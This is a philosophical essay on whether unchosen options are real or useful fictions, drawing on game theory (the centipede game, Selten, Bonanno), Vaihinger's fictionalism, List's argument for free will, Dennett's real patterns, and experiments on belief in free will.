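If ε is 1%, Ada will continue by accident at her last turn one time in a hundred, so continuing is worth 3.03 to Bob, which is still less than the 4 he gets by stopping. For Ada, continuing at the start is worth about 1.03, which is less than the 2 she gets by stopping. Both intend to stop at every turn, as in backward induction. But Bob now gets a turn in one game out of a hundred, and when he does, he knows that Ada continued by accident, so he has no reason to change what he expects her to do next.

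As long as ε is above zero, the unchosen moves sometimes happen, so they are not fictions. Anyone who watched enough games could check the forecast "Bob would stop." But Selten's answer concerns the limit, where the slips have disappeared and the moves never happen. A theorist can use the method without believing that anybody slips, so the slips look like a useful fiction. A slip is also not a choice, so even if Ada could continue by accident, it doesn't follow that she could have *decided* to continue.

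The argument also depends heavily on the slips being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that Ada is someone who always continues, and that otherwise she intends to stop but slips once in a thousand turns. When she continues, the probability that she always does so is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%, so Bob should continue. An ordinary Ada who foresaw this would want to continue on purpose, which would make her move weaker evidence that she always continues. Selten answers the question about Bob's beliefs by stipulating how Bob explains surprises.

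### The ordinary "if"

The economist Giacomo Bonanno tries to do without slips or similarity between worlds. The "if" of propositional logic caused trouble for the agent with the two bills because it makes any claim about what would follow from an act true if the agent won't perform it. But Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that this "if" is enough for someone who is still deliberating.

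His example is a hotel guest in Italy who wants a hot shower. Of the two taps, the one on the right is marked "c". The guest thinks the "c" stands for "cold", but it stands for *caldo*, "hot". A world in the model specifies the plumbing, the tap he turns and the resulting water, so there are four worlds. He is sure the hot water is on the left, so he considers only two of them possible. In one he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns the right tap and gets cold. "If I turn the right tap, I'll get cold water" is true at both, so he believes it.

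The belief isn't vacuous, because in one of his two worlds he does turn the right tap. Bonanno ensures this by assuming that a deliberating agent considers it possible that she will perform each available act. Otherwise the guest might rule out turning the right tap and so believe every claim that begins "if I turn the right tap". Bonanno also requires that the plumbing the guest considers possible be the same whichever tap he supposes he will turn. This excludes the belief that taking one box puts the million in it. The model's agent has no settled view about what it will do and no option-credences, so the model avoids the problem of the two bills by assumption.

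Once the guest has decided to turn the left tap, no worlds remain in which he turns the right one, so plain conditionals about turning it become vacuous. Bonanno then reads "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water" as restating what the guest believed before he chose. This reading requires no ranking of worlds, but it makes the sentence a report about the guest, so the sentence is true even though the right tap runs hot.

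Bonanno's model does include facts about the tap the agent doesn't turn. They come from a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of act and plumbing, whether or not anyone performs the act, and not from the meaning of "if". Bonanno has shown that we can model deliberation without comparing worlds for similarity, but not that we can model it without saying what unperformed acts would lead to.

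Another of his examples shows what the ordinary "if" leaves out when we discuss someone else's choice. Pete and Gus each draw a card from a set numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep $1,000, or he can play, which doubles the money if his card is higher than Gus's and loses it all if his card is lower. Pete has the 1 and Gus has the 2. Zack has seen only Gus's card and knows that Pete wouldn't play a card he knew to be lower, so Zack believes that if Pete plays, Pete will win. Jack has seen both cards and believes that if Pete plays, Pete will lose. Pete quits. Both beliefs are then true as ordinary conditionals, but only Jack knew what would have happened if Pete had played.

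### The ordinary "if" in the centipede game

Bonanno applied the same idea to games. A state of his model records how the game actually goes and what each player believes at the turns she gets, but no strategies. In the centipede game, Ada starts by considering plays 1 and 2 possible. Bob gets a turn in play 2 and considers plays 2 and 3 possible. Ada gets her last turn in play 3 and considers plays 3 and 4 possible. At each of these turns the player makes the better of the two moves she considers, except that Ada has to start with the worse one for Bob to get a turn.

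Ada's belief that Bob will stop if she continues isn't vacuous, because play 2 is one of the plays she considers possible. So the model covers turns that nobody gets, as long as they appear in the beliefs of a player who does get a turn. Bonanno proves that a few conditions pick out exactly the plays that backward induction allows. Each player must choose rationally, have no false beliefs and be certain what would follow each of her moves. The first player must also believe that, whatever she does, the next player will meet these conditions and will believe the same of those who move later.

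Bonanno concludes that we can explain the backward-induction play without a theory of how players revise their beliefs. This is correct in that the model doesn't include Bob's beliefs before his turn, so he has nothing to revise. But in play 2 Ada has just made a move that was worse by her own standards, and Bob still expects her to be rational at her last turn. Stalnaker denied that Bob has to expect this. Bonanno assumes that he does, so his conditions don't resolve the dispute.

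The model also can't determine whether Ada is right about Bob. She stops, so "if Ada continues, Bob stops" and "if Ada continues, Bob continues" are both true as ordinary conditionals. Bonanno accepts this limit, and *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* argues that it does no harm. In one example, two players each make a move that keeps a third from getting a turn. One does so because she thinks the third would go left, and the other because he thinks the third would go right. At least one of them is wrong, but neither will ever find out. The third player does best if the other two remain in doubt, so she would refuse to say what she would do. According to the paper, the matter needn't be settled, since we already know what the first two do and why.

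### Beliefs, conventions and Bob

If a theorist only wants to predict how a game will go, this seems right. She needs to know what the players believe would follow each move, and those beliefs don't have to be true.

A convention for filling in the rest of the tree would be enough only where the choice of convention makes no difference to the play. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* describes such a game, in which the first player can end the game or enter a second stage. Under backward induction, the second player ignores how they reached the second stage and expects sensible play from then on. Under forward induction, he asks what she could have been aiming at by entering it. One of her two plans for the second stage is always worse for her than ending the game, so he assumes she has the other plan, and he replies differently than he would under backward induction. Both methods predict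 that she ends the game at once, so a theorist who cares only about the play could adopt either.

In the centipede game, play does depend on how we fill in the moves at later turns. If Ada thinks Bob is 50% likely to continue, she will continue herself, whatever move game theorists have agreed to assign him. Such beliefs are hard to observe, because a player who stops at once may reveal little about what she expected later. Siniscalchi (2022) notes in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* that, under the standard notion of rationality, nobody can test assumptions about these beliefs by watching players' moves. Siniscalchi proposes a different criterion and shows that, if players satisfy it, suitable side bets can reveal what they believe about moves they don't expect to see.

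Ada may want more than a prediction. If she stops and later wonders whether she gave up a payoff of 4, she is asking what Bob would have done, and she can't answer that from her own beliefs. But an experimenter could tell Bob that Ada had continued when she hadn't, and watch what he does. This is McCarthy and Hayes's cut again, made in the connection between the two players. Bob's move would show whether Ada was right to stop, even if the state of her brain had made it certain that she would.

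## Fiction, simplification or fact

By misinforming Bob, an experimenter can find out what he would do if Ada continued, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone finds convenient to believe. "Fiction" is a poor word for something we can test. Supporters of the fiction answer can reply that they apply the word only to the claim that Ada *could* have continued, which an experiment on Bob doesn't test. So we need to decide what would make that claim a fiction.

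The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger gave the classic definition of a fiction in *The Philosophy of 'As If'* (1911), the book for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* calls him the father of fictionalism. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vaihinger, Hans (1852–1933)*, he held that a hypothesis is meant to be true and can be tested against evidence, while a fiction is something we know to be false and keep because it is useful. That humans descended from lower mammals is a hypothesis, since it implies that we would have seen those ancestors if we had lived at the right time and that we may still find their remains. Goethe's animal archetype was a fiction, because he didn't believe that such an animal had ever existed, only that we could regard every known species as if it were a modification of one.

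We pick the most probable of competing hypotheses and the most convenient of competing fictions. By this test, people treat the entries on a menu of options as hypotheses. If Ada is deciding between tea and coffee and the waiter tells her that the coffee urn is broken, she crosses coffee off because it isn't available. If her options were fictions, she would have to ask whether it was still useful to think of coffee as available. Similarly, a programmer who finds that the chess program lists castling after the king has moved corrects the list because castling is no longer available.

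Vaihinger counted freedom among the most important fictions. In *Hans Vaihinger's Hume*, Delaney describes the distinction between "real fictions" and "semi-fictions" as central to Vaihinger's theory. A semi-fiction conflicts only with the facts, while a real fiction also contradicts itself. Vaihinger thought freedom did both, because an act that came from nothing would have no more moral worth than one that had to happen. But his argument was about acts without causes, and Ada takes no view on whether her order has causes when she keeps tea on her list and crosses off coffee.

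### Leaving something out

"Some cups are on the table" leaves out the number of cups, their colour and what is in them. It is still true, and a full description of the table would only add to it. Physics students assume in their exercises that a slope has no friction, but a full description of the slope would contradict this. We can call a statement a simplification if a full description only adds to it, and a fiction if a full description contradicts it and we keep it anyway.

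The chess program's model contains three moves and their scores, but omits the procedure that will select one of them. We can read this omission as leaving open what selects the move, or as implying that nothing does. A full description of the machine contradicts the second reading but only adds to the first. Schwarz took something like the second reading when he called his robot's acts of will fictions, since they have no causes from the robot's perspective. But the mathematics doesn't require that reading. An engineer can delete the equation for a controller's signal to work out what a different signal would do, without claiming that the controller has stopped sending signals.

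Leaving detail out of a description doesn't make the alternatives real. "Some cups are on the table" is true whether there are three cups or five, but if there are three, the sentence gives us no reason to think there could have been five. A defender of alternatives needs to find something in the agent's model that the full description confirms. An engineer who has the chess program's code can confirm that it had several candidate moves and that its move depended on their scores, but not that the choice of move was still open. If "the program could have retreated" implies that the choice was still open, it is false in a deterministic world, and someone who keeps saying it because it is useful is a fictionalist. If it means only what the engineer can confirm, it is a true simplification.

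### Apple, banana and coconut

List thinks decision theory needs more than this. He holds that free will requires goal-directed agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's acts, and his argument about decision theory mainly concerns alternative possibilities. Intentional explanations, such as the one the teetotaller's friends rely on, start from a person's options. For instance, to explain why someone votes for a populist party, social scientists have to assume that she could have voted for another one.

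His main example is a choice function, which records what a person takes from each menu:

| On offer | She takes |
|---|---|
| apple, banana, coconut | apple |
| banana, coconut | banana |
| apple, banana | apple |

An economist would explain these choices by saying that she prefers apples to bananas and bananas to coconuts. The natural reading of the first row is that she chooses the apple when all three fruits are possible choices. Someone who denies that she ever has more than one possible act can't say this, and List considers what they could say instead.

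She could say that only the apple is really possible and that the chooser falsely believes all three fruits are. According to List, the table would then no longer record observable facts. An experimenter can see which fruits are on the counter but not which ones the chooser wrongly believes are possible. This matters because many economists rely on choices to avoid speculating about what goes on in people's heads.

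She could instead attribute the false belief to the experimenter. But suppose the chooser hasn't noticed the coconut, while the experimenter knows about all three fruits. If only the apple is possible, the experimenter believes in two false possibilities and the chooser in just one, so the chooser is nearer the truth because she failed to notice something. This is odd, since we would normally say that the experimenter understands the situation better.

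List also considers defining an option as anything that *somebody* in the same situation would take. If Alice takes the apple, Bob the banana and Chiara the coconut, all three fruits count as options for each of them. But the definition would be circular if being in "the same situation" meant having the same options. We could instead imagine an exact duplicate of Alice's world with Bob in her place, but no experimenter could observe it.

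Decision theory faces a similar difficulty when it is used to give advice. If only one act is possible, any nontrivial advice violates the principle that people ought to do only what they can.

These are good objections to the rereadings List discusses, but a determinist has a better rereading, on which a fruit is on the menu if the chooser would get it by deciding to take it. The experimenter can check this by seeing whether the fruit is on the counter and can be picked up, so it doesn't depend on anybody's false beliefs or on what other people would choose. This rereading uses McCarthy and Hayes's cut, placed where deliberation ends. It also makes sense of advice, because advice can affect which fruit the chooser decides to take.

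List would say that this is too weak for freedom, as he did about the woman whose obsession is so deep that she can't try anything else. Perhaps it is, but the choice function doesn't require anything stronger. Someone with an irresistible compulsion to take apples, who otherwise prefers bananas to coconuts, would produce the same table. The table therefore supports objective menus, but it doesn't show that taking any of the rejected fruits was possible in List's sense.

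### Gravity and the frictionless slope

Even if decision theory needed alternatives in List's sense, they might be useful fictions. Economists often say that people behave *as if* they maximised utility, without believing that people actually do, and Gilboa calls free will an illusion that rational choice requires. List replies that scientists don't treat indispensable assumptions as fictions elsewhere. Nobody sees gravity, but physicists believe in it because their best explanation of how objects fall relies on it. They also infer that the Higgs boson exists from what this particle leaves behind when it decays, almost at once. List quotes Hilary Putnam's remark that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

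His own argument has four premises:

1. We can explain and predict human behaviour reasonably well.
2. We can do so only if we understand people as agents who make choices.
3. To understand them in this way is to assume that they have free will.
4. If our best explanations can't do without an assumption, we have provisional reason to think it true.

List concludes that we have provisional reason to believe in free will. He admits that someone could consistently treat every unobservable thing in science, including gravity, as a useful device, but he rejects being a realist about gravity and a fictionalist about choice.

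The fourth premise needs care, because physicists rely on many assumptions they know to be false. Without friction, a block on a 30-degree slope accelerates at 9.8 × sin 30° = 4.9 metres per second squared. With a coefficient of friction of 0.2, it accelerates at only about 3.2. List can reply that the frictionless slope isn't indispensable, since physicists get a more accurate answer when they include friction.

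Boiling water is a harder case for List. To derive a sharp boiling point from the behaviour of molecules, physicists normally treat the water as if it contained infinitely many, because for any finite number the mathematics gives a very steep change but never a jump. Philosophers disagree about whether this assumption is indispensable. If it is, the fourth premise can't be right as it stands. List claims only that the assumptions of our best theories are approximately correct, and "infinitely many" is a reasonable approximation to the 10²⁵ or so molecules in a kettle. But this reply doesn't help with alternatives. If only one act was possible for Ada, "two acts were possible" is simply wrong, and it is hard to see what it could approximate.

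We can test choice as we tested the slope, by putting the missing detail back. Ada's microstate leaves her only one future, so her alternatives seem to disappear, as the frictionless surface did. But a physicist with the complete description could also calculate what would happen if a different signal left Ada's brain, and would find that she would get coffee. What she gets still depends on what she decides, and this dependence resembles gravity more closely than the openness of her choice does.

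This points to a gap between List's second and third premises. To explain behaviour, we may well have to treat people as agents who make choices, if making a choice means comparing acts and bringing about the one they favour. But we need a further argument to show that such agents must have several possible futures.

### Patterns in what people choose

Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) defends higher-level descriptions in another way, which doesn't depend on their being indispensable. He holds that data contain a real pattern if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The description may contain some errors, as long as it is accurate enough to be worth using.

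Preferences are patterns in this sense. With ten kinds of fruit there are 1,023 possible menus, so a complete list of somebody's choices would have 1,023 entries. If she always takes the fruit she likes best, a ranking of ten names replaces the whole list. The ranking also lets us predict her choice from a menu nobody has offered her yet, which a list of her past choices would not.

Dennett imagines a chess player in a fully deterministic world, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid is on or off, and a simple rule determines its next state from the states of its neighbours. Mathematicians know how to build a computer out of such cells, and Dennett's chess player is a computer of this kind. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell. She could also ignore the cells, work out which moves are legal and expect the computer to make one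 of the best. This would take far less work, though she would sometimes be wrong. Dennett thinks someone who saw only the cells would miss something that is really there.

A bishop retreat that this computer rejects never appears on the board. It is still part of the pattern, because the description "it plays the best legal move it can find" covers both the present position and others where a retreat would be best. Without rejected moves, the description would be only a record of the games so far. This gives opponents of the fiction answer a reason to include rejected moves that doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, because even an observer who can compute every cell would lose the short description by leaving them out. Such a reason is hard to find by looking at a single decision.

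A true summary can refer to things that nobody will find in the world. The average household may have 2.4 members, although no household contains four-tenths of a person. Similarly, it may be true that the computer could have retreated, even if no unmade retreat exists to make it true. A modal fictionalist likewise denies that there are other possible worlds but accepts that things could have been different.

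Dennett also accepts that two people may summarise the same behaviour differently, one more briefly and the other with fewer errors, and that there may be no fact about whose summary is right. This fits the dispute over whether "could" covers all thirty legal moves or only the three that the program takes seriously. Including the hopeless moves makes a summary more complete but longer. Convention may settle whether a hopeless move counts as an option, but it can't change how well the program plays or what a hopeless move would lead to.

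### What agents need possibility for

Price and Ismael ask why creatures like us use the words "could" and "would", rather than what in the world those words correspond to. An agent has to act before she knows everything that will happen, and a record of what has happened so far doesn't include the results of acts she hasn't tried. She needs information that she can apply to several possible acts in new situations. On this kind of view, we understand claims about possibility and causation once we understand how such an agent uses them.

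In a 1993 paper, Price and Peter Menzies compared causes with colours. They suggested that we have the idea of a cause because we are agents who bring about one thing as a means to another, just as we have the idea of red because we have eyes of a certain kind. A being that watched but never acted might have no use for the idea of a cause or an option.

This is pragmatism, but it isn't fictionalism. A tomato is red even though we would have no word for red if we were blind. A walker may look for the nearest stream on a map because she is thirsty, but her thirst doesn't make the map false. In the same way, Ada thinks about what coffee would be like because she needs to choose, and it may still be true that she would enjoy it.

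On a stricter view, leading to good decisions is all that makes a model with options good. This leaves unexplained why some models work better than others. If Ada's model represents the coffee as fresh when it has been standing since dawn, she will tend to choose badly, and the obvious explanation is that her model is wrong about the coffee. Price and Ismael can accept this. Their account explains only why agents look for facts of this sort, so to find out whether "Ada could have ordered coffee" is true, we have to look at Ada and the café.

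### Deciding as finding out

The blog post *Decisions are not about changing the world* rejects more than the fictionalist does. It compares a person making a decision to a passenger holding a toy steering wheel. Her brain is good at predicting where the car will go, and she experiences its predictions as choices. According to the post, she never changes anything and only learns which of the possible worlds she lives in.

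The post uses this idea to simplify decision problems. We list the possible worlds and note what each is worth. Suppose two people who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma. In one possible world both cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each, and in the other both defect and receive $1,000 each. In no possible world do they choose differently, so we don't need to consider that outcome. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem also has just two possible worlds, and the person who takes one box is richer.

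The method works less well in another of the post's examples. A homeowner hears that she may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter demanding $1,000, but only if either she has no termites and would pay on receiving it, or she has termites and would refuse. The probability of termites is p.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
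| Would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

On average, a person who would refuse is better off by $1,000 × (1 − p), which is $900 if p is 10%. The post concludes that not paying is always better. But only two of the four worlds contain a letter, and in those two the payer loses $1,000 while the refuser loses $1,000,000. Once the letter has arrived, paying is much better if we count only the worlds that fit what the homeowner knows.

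The post counts all four worlds because it treats her response as settled before the predictor writes. That may be the right way to see the problem, and causal theorists would also tell her to refuse, since paying doesn't get rid of termites. But even with the worlds listed, she still has to decide what to hold fixed before she knows which of them to compare, and the post said it would avoid such questions.

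A more basic objection is that someone who is only finding out which world she lives in has no use for advice. When one reader took the post to be recommending a method of making decisions, the author replied that it wasn't, because making decisions would require a freedom that physics rules out. Yet the post also claims that its view "lets us make better decisions", and admits the irony. Advice can affect people in a deterministic world, and the post suggests that the two players would probably cooperate after reading it. But to say that the advice made them choose *better*, we have to compare what they did with an alternative, namely what they would have done without it.

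The comparison with a toy steering wheel also fails, as another reader noticed, because cars have real steering wheels too, and we can tell the two apart by disconnecting them. Disconnecting a toy wheel doesn't change where the car goes. But if we disconnect the chess program's search from the board, the knight doesn't capture anything, so the search is like a real steering wheel.

*Learning can be deciding* reverses the post's idea. If I want to know how warm this room will be in ten minutes, the answer depends on whether I open the windows or switch on the air conditioning, so I may find out by deciding. Even if every decision teaches us something about the world, it doesn't follow that we only observe what happens, because in some cases we would have learned something different if we had decided differently.

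The author also defends the view by replacing "true" with "useful" and "exists" with "is usefully modelled as". Readers replied that agents and counterfactuals would then exist after all, as long as models that include them are useful. They also pointed out that we can't judge how useful a model is without relying on some claims about what is true. This defence seems to me the weakest part of the view, because "nobody ever changes the world" would itself be only a claim about which models are useful.

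### Useful models and useful beliefs

Some philosophers defend belief in free will because they think society depends on it. This defense has little to do with the claim that representing options helps an agent select an act. The chess program benefits from comparing three moves without having any beliefs about free will, and a philosopher who has given up the belief still compares dishes before ordering. Evidence that the belief is useful is not evidence that representing options is useful, or vice versa, and neither would show that alternatives are real.

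In *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality of Illusion* (2009), Saul Smilansky argues that illusion about free will is morally necessary. He thinks the kind of free will that libertarians believe in is impossible, and that we have to be both compatibilists and hard determinists, who hold that determinism rules out free will. In *Free Will as an Epistemically Innocent False Belief* (2023), Tollon quotes him explaining that people under an illusion hold a false belief without fully realising that it is false. An illusion therefore stops working on anyone who fully realises this, while one of Vaihinger's fictions can still be used by people who know it is false. A physicist can go on using the frictionless slope after a student objects that real slopes have friction.

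Psychologists have tested whether people behave worse when they doubt free will. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, gave 30 students one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage dismissed free will as an illusion, and the other didn't mention it. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer that showed each answer unless they pressed the space bar, supposedly because of a fault. Those who read the passage against free will pressed it less often, which the researchers counted as cheating.

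Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this result. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues repeated the experiment with 621 people in 2020 and found a difference in cheating of only 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.22. The passages also failed to change what people believed about free will, so the experiment couldn't show whether changing that belief would affect cheating.

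*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, by Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2023), combines 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it. But after correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found no evidence that this had any further effect on how people thought or behaved.

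This is strong evidence against the idea that a short text can make people dishonest by undermining their belief in free will. It is weaker evidence against Smilansky, whose claim is about what would happen if people lost the belief permanently. No laboratory experiment has tested that, so his claim depends on his arguments.

Tollon defends the belief on different grounds, arguing that even if it is false, it may help people acquire true beliefs. He borrows the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of epistemic innocence. A false belief is epistemically innocent if it significantly helps someone acquire true beliefs and no other belief available to them at the time would do the same. The standard example is BX, a musician who became quadriplegic after a car accident and whose partner then left him. He came to believe that they were still together. The delusion may have made him more willing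 to engage with his doctors, and so to learn how to live with his injuries.

Tollon thinks belief in free will has three benefits. It gives people a more coherent sense of themselves, which makes them more willing to explore and learn. It also leads them to give reasons for what they do, which others can then challenge. For example, academics who rated men's applications above otherwise identical ones from women said the men were more competent, and someone could show them that this reason was wrong. Finally, it gives people a sense of control, which tends to go with psychological health. Tollon cites a 1977 study in which people with paralysing injuries coped better if they held themselves responsible for the accident than if they blamed chance or someone else.

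These benefits are plausible, but they probably don't come from believing in free will. The accident study compared people who explained their injuries differently, and a determinist can also think that an accident was her own doing. She can also give reasons for her decisions and listen to criticism of them. For all three benefits, she needs only to believe that her decisions depend on her reasons and affect what happens to her.

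This creates a problem for the second condition. Tollon admits this condition is the weakest point of his argument, because many people don't believe in free will and may still enjoy the benefits. He replies that the condition concerns particular people, and that for some of them every other explanation of how it feels to act may seem too implausible to take seriously. That may be true of someone who has never thought about the matter. But anyone who can follow the example of the chess program can instead believe that her decision makes a difference even if something earlier determines it. This belief would give her the same confidence, and she wouldn't have to give it up if determinism turned out to be true.
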